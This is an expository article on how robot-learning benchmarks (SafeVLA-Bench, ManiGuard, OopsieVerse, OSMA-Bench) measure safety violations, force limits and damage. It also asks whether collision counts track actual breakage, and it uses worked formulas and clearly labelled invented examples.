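The force limit is 200 newtons and the anchor is 400 newtons. A peak of 201 newtons scores 1/200, or 0.005. A peak of 500 newtons would score 300/200, or 1.5, but the formula caps scores at 1. The other anchors are 10 millimetres, 30 degrees, 5 centimetres of slip and 174 newton-metres. Any contact of the arm with itself scores 1.

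| Worst event in the episode | Violation count | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force of 201 N | 1 | 0.005 |
| Peak force of 300 N | 1 | 0.5 |
| Peak force of 500 N | 1 | 1 |
| Bystander object moves 6 mm | 1 | 0.2 |
| Bystander object moves 10 mm | 1 | 1 |
| Bystander object falls off the table | 1 | 1 |

Each episode gets the score of its largest violation, or 0 if it is safe, and the index is the average of these scores. The index distinguishes a slight excess from a large one, but not a 10-millimetre push from a fall to the floor. It also ignores how many violations an episode contains. Fan's group cautions that equal scores under different constraints don't mean equal harm.

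Policies can rank differently on frequency and severity. The table compares π0, its successor π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5 on RoboCasa365. The columns for unsafe failures, all unsafe episodes and average depth are calculated from the published figures.

| Policy | Unsafe successes (% of all episodes) | Unsafe failures (%) | All unsafe episodes (%) | Severity index | Average depth of unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
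| π0 | 12.3 | 43.6 | 55.9 | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| π0.5 | 19.8 | 29.0 | 48.8 | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 26.3 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 0.268 | 0.45 |

π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of the nine policies but the worst severity index, and π0.5 had the best index. Fan and colleagues present this as a disagreement between frequency and severity. Part of it arises because the first column covers only successes, while the index also covers failures. π0 failed more often, and many of its failures were unsafe, so over all episodes it was both less safe than π0.5 and more severe.

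The comparison between π0 and GR00T-N1.5 isolates severity better. GR00T-N1.5 had slightly more unsafe episodes, but the difference is small enough to be chance. π0's unsafe episodes went further past the limits, with the average depth differing by about a quarter.

The labels can also be used to train a policy. Fan's group collected 1,600 episodes of π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial, paired safe successes with unsafe ones from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe ones. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. In nearly all the violations in the training data, a bystander object moved more than 5 millimetres, so the policy probably learned mainly to stop nudging objects. The experiment used the same limits to define safety in training and testing, so it doesn't show whether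 the trained policy would break fewer objects.

### Moving the limits

Since the simulator had stored the signals, Fan and colleagues could rescore the same episodes under other limits. These are averages over the policies, in per cent:

| Change | LIBERO: safe episodes | RoboCasa365: safe episodes | RoboCasa365: unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Force limit 100 N | 60.9 | 26.3 | 71.1 |
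| Force limit 500 N | 87.0 | 76.8 | 25.5 |
| Displacement limit 10 mm | 80.3 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| Displacement limit 50 mm | 84.5 | 49.3 | 45.7 |
| Tilt limit 30° | 79.1 | 53.0 | 41.2 |
| 500 N, 50 mm, 30° and 176 N·m together | 94.9 | 81.8 | 19.0 |

The force limit has by far the largest effect on how many episodes count as safe. On RoboCasa365, the same robot movements count as safe in about a quarter of episodes with a limit of 100 newtons and in about three quarters with a limit of 500. The share of unsafe episodes therefore means little unless the force limit is reported with it.

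Rankings are more stable than the rates. Fan's group compared them with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of policy pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. The average over six moderate changes was 0.84, but this includes many comparisons in which the change had no effect, such as every change to the torque limit. Where at least one value changed, the average was 0.75. Halving the force limit lowered it to 0.55 for the safety rate, so more than one pair in five switched order. Raising the force limit to 500 newtons changed the top policy for safety in all five suites, counting new ties as changes. The claim that rankings are stable under moderate changes therefore holds better for tilt than for force.

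How long a violation lasts depends on the signal. In a typical LIBERO episode with excessive force, the longest run above the limit lasted one control step (0.05 seconds), compared with four steps on RoboCasa365. A displaced bystander object typically stayed beyond its limit for 42 to 47 steps, and a tilted object for 24 to 57.

Displacement violations last for many steps partly because of how they are defined, since a cup the robot has pushed aside stays away from its starting point. An indicator cost summed over steps would therefore be about 40 times as high for the nudged cup as for a hard knock. Requiring a force violation to last at least two steps removes 64% of force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa365. Even then, 26 to 46% of successes on RoboCasa365 remain unsafe.

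### What the 200 newtons refer to

ISO/TS 15066 is a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, it treats any unintended contact with a person as a hazard that must not go beyond the onset of pain. The specification lists limits for 29 locations on the body. The contents page from DIN, the German standards body, places these limits in an annex marked "informative", which means they are guidance rather than requirements.

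The right limit depends on the shape and type of contact as well as its location on the body. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, explains that the specification gives force limits for blunt contacts and pressure limits for semi-sharp ones. Shape matters because a smaller contact area should cause pain at a lower force, according to a hypothesis by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV, 2019). The specification's basic values apply to *quasi-static* contact, in which a slow robot clamps a body part. Scaling factors convert them for *transient* contact, which is a brief impact. Impacts to the head and neck are not allowed.

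Sources disagree about the evidence behind the limits. The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* attributes them to a University of Mainz study of pain in 100 people. A later report by DGUV says the limits come from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments with people. The Fraunhofer slides list both verified values from volunteers and unverified values from the literature, which probably explains the disagreement.

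It is less clear whether ISO/TS 15066 still applies after the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, or whether any force or pressure limits changed. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, refers readers to either ISO/TS 15066 or ISO 10218-2:2025 for these limits. That suggests the revised standard now contains such limits too, but a vendor's guide isn't enough to settle either question. SafeVLA-Bench refers to the 2016 text of ISO/TS 15066.

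A single limit of 200 newtons doesn't account for the body part, the type of contact or the shape of the surface. Fan and colleagues call it a stand-in for simulation and say that it doesn't certify a robot as safe. They use the factor of two between the limits for quasi-static and transient contact to set the anchor at 400 newtons. But most of the force violations they recorded lasted only 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, which looks more like impact than clamping. One could argue, by the specification's own logic, for using the higher limit from the start. The results at 500 newtons suggest that this would remove many violations.

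The larger difficulty is that there are no people in the simulated scenes. The onset of pain in a hand says little about when a wine glass breaks or falls. Suppose a glass weighs 150 grams, has a foot with a radius of 3.5 centimetres and doesn't slide. A sideways push at a height of 20 centimetres tips it over if the force exceeds:

$$F=\frac{m\,g\,r}{h}=\frac{0.15\times 9.81\times 0.035}{0.20}\approx 0.26\ \text{N}$$

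That is almost 800 times less than the limit. A force of 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms, could also crush the glass, but it might not even scratch a sturdy oven. SafeVLA-Bench would detect the falling glass through its displacement limit, if active, but would miss a glass that cracked in place under 150 newtons. Its library includes a stricter limit of 50 newtons for fragile held objects, but the main score doesn't use it. OopsieVerse instead gives each object its own damage limit.

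A force limit doesn't make a dangerous tool safe. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot is acceptable while handling a knife.

### Errors in simulated force

Fan's group warns that the measured forces may be inaccurate. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind both suites, computes contact once per simulation step, which smooths out brief, high peaks. The magnitudes also depend partly on the engine. Such inaccuracy matters most for LIBERO, where a typical force violation lasts a single control step.

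A simple model shows why the engine's settings matter. If a body of mass m hits a springy surface of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is:

$$F=v\sqrt{m\,k}$$

InMotion gives the ISO/TS 15066 spring constant for the hand and fingers as 75. If the unit is newtons per millimetre, a 2-kilogram mass moving at 0.25 metres per second would hit a hand with a peak force of about 97 newtons. The same movement would produce about 354 newtons against a cupboard with an assumed stiffness of 1,000 newtons per millimetre. The first force is well within the limit and the second is far beyond it. In a simulator, stiffness depends partly on the settings of the contact model, so the same movement could pass in one physics engine and fail in another.

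Tests on physical robots haven't resolved this yet. In a pilot, Fan and colleagues ran 40 episodes on a small SO-101 arm, and one of the researchers judged bystander movement and grasp stability from video. Of the 26 successes, four were unsafe because the object slipped or fell before its intended release and still ended up in the box. Unsafe successes therefore occur outside simulation too, but the pilot couldn't test the 200-newton threshold because the arm has no calibrated force sensors.

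### Limits in other benchmarks

*ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) simulates a mobile robot that rearranges objects in apartments. A subtask fails if the cumulative collision force on the robot exceeds a limit. One standard for a good picking demonstration is that this total stays below 5,000 newtons and the robot doesn't drop the object. Shukla, Tao and Su use such rules mainly to select training data.

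Cumulative force can't be compared with peak force. If the software adds the force once per control step, at 20 steps per second, a rub of 50 newtons reaches a ceiling of 5,000 newtons after 5 seconds, while a single impact of 3,000 newtons stays below it. The total also depends on the step length, as a count of collision steps does. Fan's group left these ceilings out of SafeVLA-Bench because they apply to a different quantity.

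*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives limits for 200 household tasks but none for force. An object counts as toppled if it tilts more than 45 degrees in cluttered and cabinet tasks, 30 degrees in stacking and jar tasks, or 15 degrees if it carries liquid. It counts as dropped if it ends up at floor level. A spill is a loss of more than 15% of a container's simulated liquid. In one group of tasks, the robot must not touch the food at all.

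| Benchmark | Force | Movement of objects | Tilt or turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA-Bench | 200 N peak | Bystander: 5 mm | Held object: 15° |
| RoboPRO | 10 N, sustained, on fixed furniture | Bystander: 1 cm | Bystander: about 6° |
| ManiSkill-HAB, picking | 5,000 N, cumulative | No drop | No limit in this rule |
| ManiGuard | None | Fall to the floor | 15°, 30° or 45° |

ManiGuard's limits fit the object better than a single tilt limit does, and the benchmark also measures spills directly. In a cup with a 4-centimetre radius, a slow tilt of 15 degrees raises the liquid at the rim by about 1.1 centimetres, so a half-full cup could tilt past 15 degrees without spilling. But the 15% spill allowance lets a cup holding 250 millilitres lose 37 millilitres, enough to ruin a laptop. Because it has no limit on force or small movements, the benchmark can also miss a hard knock that leaves a plate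 upright.

This may explain why no policy committed a violation in the cluttered tasks, where the robot retrieves an object from among dense tableware. The policies' rates of safe success still ranged from 0 to 81.2%. They may have been careful or inactive, but a limit of 5 millimetres could well have produced a different violation count from the same episodes.

Peng and colleagues also compared simulation with a physical Franka arm. They tested three policies under matched conditions, which gave 12 pairs of results, each based on 30 simulated and 30 physical episodes. Simulated and physical results were closely correlated for success rates (0.91) and safe success rates (0.88). The correlation for violation rates was 0.09, so the simulated rate could practically not be used to predict the physical one.

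Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a connection. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from about −0.51 to 0.63. The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a human operator judged violations on the real arm, while software judged them in simulation. The mismatch in results could therefore come from the physics or from the different ways of applying the limits.

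## Checking whether the count tracks damage

A collision count tracks damage if a lower count usually goes with less damage. This has to hold between policies, because researchers use the count to choose among them, and between episodes of one policy, because they use it to find the runs that need fixing. The metrics so far don't show whether it does. Pham and colleagues state that their contact flag carries no information about force or damage, and the severity index in SafeVLA-Bench measures how far a signal exceeds a limit, not whether anything broke.

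### A test of counts against damage

A direct test would go as follows:

1. Run ten or more policies on the same routes or tasks, in rooms with objects that can break.
2. Log the collision steps, the collision events and the distance travelled in every episode.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the counts assess the damage afterwards, as broken objects, repair cost or injury to a test dummy.
4. Rank the policies by count and by damage, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.
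5. Repeat the comparison among the episodes of each policy.

*Spearman's rank correlation* is a suitable measure of agreement. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With D_i for the difference between the two ranks of policy i and n for the number of policies, and without ties, it is:

$$\rho_S=1-\frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

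Here is an invented result for five policies:

| Policy | Collision steps per episode | Repair cost per 100 episodes | Rank by steps | Rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | $10 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | $60 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 9 | $20 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 14 | $90 | 4 | 5 |
| T | 30 | $30 | 5 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Chance could easily produce this moderate agreement, because 27 of the 120 possible orders of five policies would agree at least as well. The test therefore needs more policies.

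Step 5 matters because comparing episodes within a policy and comparing policies can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one policy drives fast and rarely hits anything, while another moves slowly and often bumps into furniture. Episodes with more collisions may have more damage within each policy, yet the fast policy may break more than the slow one despite having fewer collisions. Longer routes also increase both collisions and breakages, so the test has to compare episodes on the same route or divide both quantities by distance.

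### The closest published evidence

A single search of arXiv in October 2026 found no study comparing collision counts with measured breakage, repair cost or injury, on hardware or in simulation. A wider search might find one. Several studies examine part of the relationship between contact and damage.

The closest check is a simulation in *Crowd against the machine* (Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues, 2021). A small wheeled robot had to travel 40 metres along a corridor full of simulated pedestrians, in 100 scenarios with different crowds. One controller drove straight at the goal and ignored the crowd, another treated people as stationary obstacles, and a third predicted their movements. Ranking the controllers by collisions per second gave the same order as ranking them by energy absorbed.

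This is only weak support for counting. Three controllers can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated measures would produce the same ranking one time in six. One controller was designed to ignore people, so almost any safety measure should separate it from the others. The robot could not exceed 1 metre per second, which limited how much the impacts could differ. Grzeskowiak and colleagues measured energy, not injury, although they cite earlier work that links mass, speed and kinetic energy to potential injury.

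*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes collision tests on pig feet, used as a substitute for human hands, with varied impactor shapes, masses and robot speeds. The feet could recoil, whereas most earlier injury studies held the body part in place as a worst case. Such tests can establish which impacts cause injury.

Driving research has a severity measure that a robot benchmark could copy. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports the change in a vehicle's velocity at impact beside the collision rate, to separate parking-lot taps from serious crashes. It calls this change one of the strongest predictors of injury risk in crashes between vehicles. If two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ meet at a relative speed v and don't bounce apart, the first one's velocity changes by:

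$$\Delta v_1=\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v$$

If a 50-kilogram robot runs into a 12-kilogram toddler at 0.6 metres per second, the toddler's velocity changes by 0.48 metres per second and the robot's by 0.12. The lighter body's velocity changes more, which is one reason the kind of obstacle matters as well as the speed.

*NeuronsGym* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the collision count with the share of the path that the robot covers without a collision, to account for long routes and for sliding along walls. The paper compares the two measures on four trajectories but doesn't measure damage.

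For the three 200-step episodes from the section on units, this share would be 0.80 for A (one 40-step scrape), 0.975 for B (five taps) and 0.995 for C (one hard hit) at constant speed. The hard hit still gets the best score. Time that a robot spends standing pressed against a wall also doesn't affect the share, because the robot covers no distance.

### How OopsieVerse calculates damage

OopsieVerse, released in June 2026, estimates damage instead of counting contacts. Balaji and colleagues give every object, including the robot, a *health* value that starts at 100 and can fall to 0. If an object has several rigid parts, its health is that of its most damaged part. At each physics step, the software adds up mechanical, thermal and fluid damage and subtracts the total from the health value.

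For mechanical damage, it splits each contact force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration and a component across it. The first is large when something knocks the object into motion, and the second when something presses on the object without moving it. With F∥ and F⊥ for the summed sizes of these components, the damage in one step is:

$$d_{\text{mech}}=\Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-E,\;0\big)$$

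α and β weight the two kinds of force, E is the load that the part can bear, and Λ is the number of health points lost per unit of excess load. The software adds the sizes of the forces, so opposing forces don't cancel. If two fingers squeeze an egg with 20 newtons each, the net force is zero but the load is 40 newtons (with β = 1).

The parameters vary widely between objects. The last two columns below follow from the published values, for a force along the acceleration and assuming loads are in newtons.

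| Object | α | E | Λ | Damage starts at | Ruined in one step at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1 | 15 | 100 | 15 N | 16 N |
| Vase | 1 | 30 | 10 | 30 N | 40 N |
| Plate | 1 | 50 | 10 | 50 N | 60 N |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 150 | 1 | 150 N | 250 N |
| Bag of flour | 0.1 | 150 | 100 | 1,500 N | 1,510 N |

The model would have detected that the vase broke in the kitchen errand, because the software tracks all the forces on an object, not just those from the robot. If the vase weighs half a kilogram, falls 1 metre and stops within 10 milliseconds, the floor exerts an average force of more than 200 newtons on it, far more than the vase can bear.

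Heat and liquid damage work similarly. Thermal damage is proportional to how far an object's temperature lies outside a permitted range. Fluid damage depends on the number of simulated liquid particles touching the object. A laptop tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points for each one above that, so 40 particles ruin it in a single step. Only the OmniGibson version of the software models heat and liquid damage, while the RoboCasa version is limited to mechanical damage.

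### The long scrape and the hard hit

This example applies the model to episodes A, B and C, assuming that both force weights are 1, the threshold is 50 newtons, the scale is 0.1 points per newton and each control step contains one physics step. The forces are invented too.

| Episode | Force in each collision step | Collision steps | Collision events | Health lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one long scrape | 10 N | 40 | 1 | 0 |
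| B: five taps | 60 N | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: one hard hit | 250 N | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The scrape stays below the threshold, so it causes no health loss however long it lasts. The hit exceeds the threshold by 200 newtons and removes 0.1 × 200 = 20 health points. Across the three episodes, the number of collision steps has a rank correlation of −1 with health lost, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The number of collision events has a correlation of 0 with health lost.

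The reversal depends on the force of the scrape. At 55 newtons, 40 steps of scraping would add up to 20 points, the same as the hit. At 60 newtons, they would add up to 40 points, and the step count would rank A and C correctly.

Like the step count, the damage total has the weakness of depending on the length of a physics step. The formula subtracts a fixed amount per step, so halving the step length doubles the damage from the same sustained load unless Λ is also halved.

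### Policies tested and trained on damage

Balaji and colleagues built 32 tasks, 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa, from 21 designs. Most of the tasks have a tempting shortcut that reaches the goal but risks damage. They tested GR00T, a vision-language-action policy from Nvidia, without further training:

| Task | Completed (%) | Completed without damage (%) | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
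| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8 | 4 | 71.3 |
| Open a microwave door | 92 | 4 | 33.6 |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28 | 8 | 85.0 |
| Ignite wood | 60 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Open a single door | 92 | 32 | 50.7 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92 | 12 | 41.5 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20 | 20 | 29.3 |
| Turn on a stove | 88 | 8 | 0.2 |

The last value may be a misprint for 21.9, since the paper prints it as 0.2192. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests 25 episodes per task rather than the 30 in the description. An older policy, π0, succeeded 17.5% of the time on average across the four RoboCasa tasks, and never without damage. GR00T succeeded 73% of the time on average, and 18% of the time without damage.

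In the counter-to-microwave task, no successful episode caused damage, but the average health was only 29.3, so the failed episodes must have caused a lot of damage. Because the software averages health over the whole episode, an object that breaks at the start lowers the average far more than one that breaks at the end.

The damage signal also helped in training. Human operators recorded demonstrations of five tasks, with live health bars on the screen for half of the demonstrations. A policy trained on all the countertop-wiping demonstrations always finished the task, but finished it safely only 35% of the time. Across the five tasks, policies finished safely substantially more often when they were trained on demonstrations recorded with live health bars, or on data from which the software had removed damaging parts.

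Adding a damage penalty to reinforcement learning raised the rate of safe completion from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box, from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from almost 0% to over 80% for placing a plate. Without the penalty, the plate policy learned to drop the plate because that was the fastest way to get it to the counter.

The researchers then ran two policies for each of two tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water, on a physical Franka arm. One policy had learned from demonstrations recorded without health feedback, the other from episodes in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above. Each policy had ten trials per task, and these are the combined results, with the four outcomes calculated from the published rates:

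| Training data | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without health feedback | 5% | 65% | 20% | 10% |
| Filtered by simulated health | 65% | 10% | 20% | 5% |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 of 20 trials to 3 of 20. The 95% intervals, 53 to 89% and 5 to 36%, don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real despite the small number of trials.

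This is good evidence that training on simulated damage can prevent accidents on a physical robot, but much weaker evidence that health points measure damage accurately. Balaji and colleagues couldn't observe health on the physical arm, so they judged whether fragile objects had toppled or water had reached a laptop. They didn't check whether an object that loses 40 points in simulation is more damaged in reality than one that loses 20. They also report no collision counts, so their results can't show how often the count and the damage score disagree.

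### Speed and the kind of obstacle

Where no damage model is available, speed and the kind of obstacle give a rough idea of severity. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, record both in OSMA-Bench, a set of 625 simulated kitchen scenarios from October 2026. The scenarios combine five room layouts, seven routes and 18 obstacles. Each obstacle belongs to one of three *caution tiers*:

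- Living: a baby, a boy, a girl, an adult, a dog or a cat.
- Fragile: for example wine, hot chocolate, a vase or a table lamp.
- Robust: for example a trash bin, a cushion or a cardboard box.

The tiers are ordered by judged rather than measured harm, following the usual principles of risk assessment. A collision can injure a living being, which may also move unexpectedly. Fragile objects can break or spill, while a collision with a robust object usually does little harm.

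The benchmark changes the obstacle but keeps the layout, route and obstacle position the same, so it can show whether a robot is more careful near a child than near a bin. For each of the 35 combinations of layout and route, the *Semantic Sensitivity Index* compares the robot's behaviour across the tiers. It uses the smallest distance to the obstacle, as well as speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) divided by the distance. The index is 1 if the robot is always most careful near living beings and least careful near robust objects, 0 on average if the tier makes no difference, and −1 if the order is reversed.

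Bae and colleagues tested four vision-language-action policies and eight vision-language models. The vision-language models controlled the robot in two ways. In VoxPoser, they wrote a short program that set a distance and a speed for each obstacle. In PIVOT, they picked the next waypoint from numbered points on an image. Each range below covers all the policies or models in its group.

| Group | Successes without a collision (%) | Sensitivity index | Collision steps | Speed at first contact (m/s) |
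|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action | 41 to 58 | −0.60 to −0.26 | 17 to 31 | 0.43 to 0.48 |
| PIVOT | 78 to 90 | −0.14 to 0.13 | 40 to 130 | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| VoxPoser | 95 to 99.5 | 0.17 to 0.49 | 36 to 287 | 0.42 to 0.68 |

None of the groups came close to an index of 1. The negative values for the vision-language-action policies rest on just six of the 35 combinations, because the index uses only episodes that every policy in the group completed without a collision. Over all episodes, these policies scored between −0.05 and −0.02, so the kind of obstacle made practically no difference to them.

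The collision steps must be averages over only the episodes with contact. The published figure for Qwen3.5-4B under VoxPoser is 287, but it succeeded without a collision in 98% of episodes and no episode lasts more than 500 steps, so an average over all episodes couldn't exceed 10.

The number of collision steps does not reliably indicate how fast the robot was moving when it hit something. Among the eight VoxPoser models, the rank correlation between collision steps and speed at first contact, calculated from the published averages, is −0.93. Qwen3.5-4B had eight times as many collision steps as Qwen3.5-9B but a lower speed at first contact, 0.42 against 0.68 metres per second. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, its first impact had only about 38% as much energy. A robot that touches something slowly may keep pressing against it, which would explain the pattern. However,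 the VoxPoser figures come from few collisions, and the correlation was about −0.3 for PIVOT and 0.2 for the four vision-language-action policies.

Even the share of episodes with a collision can be a misleading measure of damage. On average, about 16% of successes under PIVOT included a collision, compared with about 51% for the vision-language-action policies. But the PIVOT robots were moving about 60% faster at first contact, which means roughly 2.6 times the kinetic energy. Multiplying the collision share by the energy gives PIVOT only about a fifth less impact energy per success, even though its collision share was less than a third as large. This is a rough estimate, because the speeds include failed episodes and squaring the average speed doesn't give the average squared speed.

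A robot controlled by Qwen3.5-9B under VoxPoser can fail to slow down near a child even when the model gives suitable speeds in its answers. When the researchers prompted the model only for a suitable distance and speed, its answers followed the tiers almost perfectly, with an index of 0.98. The programs it wrote to control the robot specified 49% of normal speed near living beings and 91% near robust objects, but the slower speed did not take effect in any episode.

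In about two thirds of episodes, the program had attached the speed limit to the wrong object. In almost all the others, the limit applied within an average of 30 centimetres of the obstacle, but the program also required the robot to stay more than 40 centimetres away, so the robot never entered the slow zone. The researchers fixed this by asking for the distance first, then for a speed and a zone large enough to take effect. When the zone was still too small, they enlarged it themselves.

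| Average speed divided by distance | Living | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1.04 per second | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| With the fix | 0.49 per second | 0.65 | 0.85 |

A value of 1 per second means the robot would reach the obstacle in one second if it drove straight toward the obstacle. If one layout and route had these values, both rows would score a perfect 1 on this part of the index, because the score depends only on their order. The size of the difference also matters, because the fixed robot is much gentler near living beings.

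The fix also lowered the success rate from 99.5% to 96.5%. All 22 failures happened near living beings. In 17 of them, the robot ran out of time without touching anything, often because it had slowed to about a fifth of its normal speed.

For π0.5-OpenTau, one of the vision-language-action policies, the researchers let a vision-language model choose among several possible movements. Success without a collision rose from 37.9% to 44.6%, but the sensitivity index fell from −0.06 to −0.20. The robot had become no better at adjusting its caution to the obstacle, but the collision results alone would have suggested that it was safer.

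### False alarms and missed harm

A collision count can overestimate or underestimate damage. The examples below assume the count excludes contact between the gripper and its target, as manipulation benchmarks usually do.

| What happens | Does it count as a collision? | Is there damage? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's side slides lightly along a wall | Yes, at every step | No |
| The robot pushes a cushion out of its way | Yes | No |
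| A box in the gripper presses against a bag of flour | Yes, if the box counts as part of the robot | No |
| The gripper crushes the egg it was told to pick up | No | Yes |
| The robot lets go of a plate too high above the counter | No | Yes |
| The robot spills water on a laptop | No | Yes |
| The gripper gets too close to a fire | No | Yes |

In one case from the cereal-box task, more contact can be the safer choice. The shelf held wine, beer and a wine glass on one side and a paper bag, apparently the bag of flour, on the other. The policy trained on both damaging and harmless demonstrations often pushed the box against the fragile objects. The policy trained on filtered data more often steered towards the bag, even though it had to push against the bag to fit the box in. In the damage model, the bag can take 100 times as much force as the beer bottle or the wine glass. On a count of contacts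 with bystander objects, the safer policy would score no better for this choice and might even rank lower.

The list of expected damage for the 21 task designs also suggests how much a count can miss. Only two entries, for shelving the cereal box and for driving up to an object to pick it up, clearly mention delicate objects that the robot should leave alone. Four designs involve heat or liquid. In most of the others, the damage affects the target, a door or knob the robot has to operate, or the robot itself. Balaji and colleagues chose the tasks to cover many kinds of damage, so these proportions don't show how often each kind would occur in a real home.

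### Counts as a cautious screen

One could still defend the count as a cautious first check. Damage models depend on numbers that someone has to set by hand, and some of the choices look arbitrary. In OopsieVerse, a beer bottle starts to take damage at 15 newtons and a wine bottle at 50, although both are glass. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their models are approximations and suggest copying a similar object's values and adjusting them by trial. A contact count requires none of these numbers. If the robot and everything it carries touched nothing they shouldn't have, they can't have broken a bystander object by hitting it.

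The objection to hand-set thresholds is fair, but their exact values don't always change which policy ranks as safer. In the comparison of A and C, the hard hit is worse than the 10-newton scrape at any threshold above about 4 newtons, and the lowest threshold among the published objects is 15. If the scrape were 60 newtons instead, it would be worse than the hit at a threshold of 50 newtons but count as harmless at 60. Researchers can halve and double every threshold to check whether the policies keep their order.

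The value of the screen depends on how much damage it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose that 1,000 episodes turn out as follows:

| | Damage | No damage |
|---|---|---|
| At least one counted collision | 14 | 286 |
| No counted collision | 6 | 694 |

Episodes with a collision are about five times as likely to include damage as episodes without one (4.7% against 0.9%), so the collision screen is informative. But it misses 6 of the 20 damaging episodes, and more than 95% of the episodes it flags include no damage. Counting every touch as a collision would also flag the crushed egg, but it would flag every successful grasp and still miss the burnt gripper.

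These numbers are invented, but researchers could obtain simulated ones from OopsieVerse by logging contacts and health in the same episodes. If nearly all the mechanical damage occurred in episodes with counted collisions, whether the thresholds were halved or doubled, the count would be a sound first check for such damage. If many damaging episodes had no counted collision, a count of zero would be weak evidence of safety, even as a first check. Simulated results would still depend on the damage model, so the next step would be to repeat the test on a physical robot with cheap glasses and plates and count what breaks.
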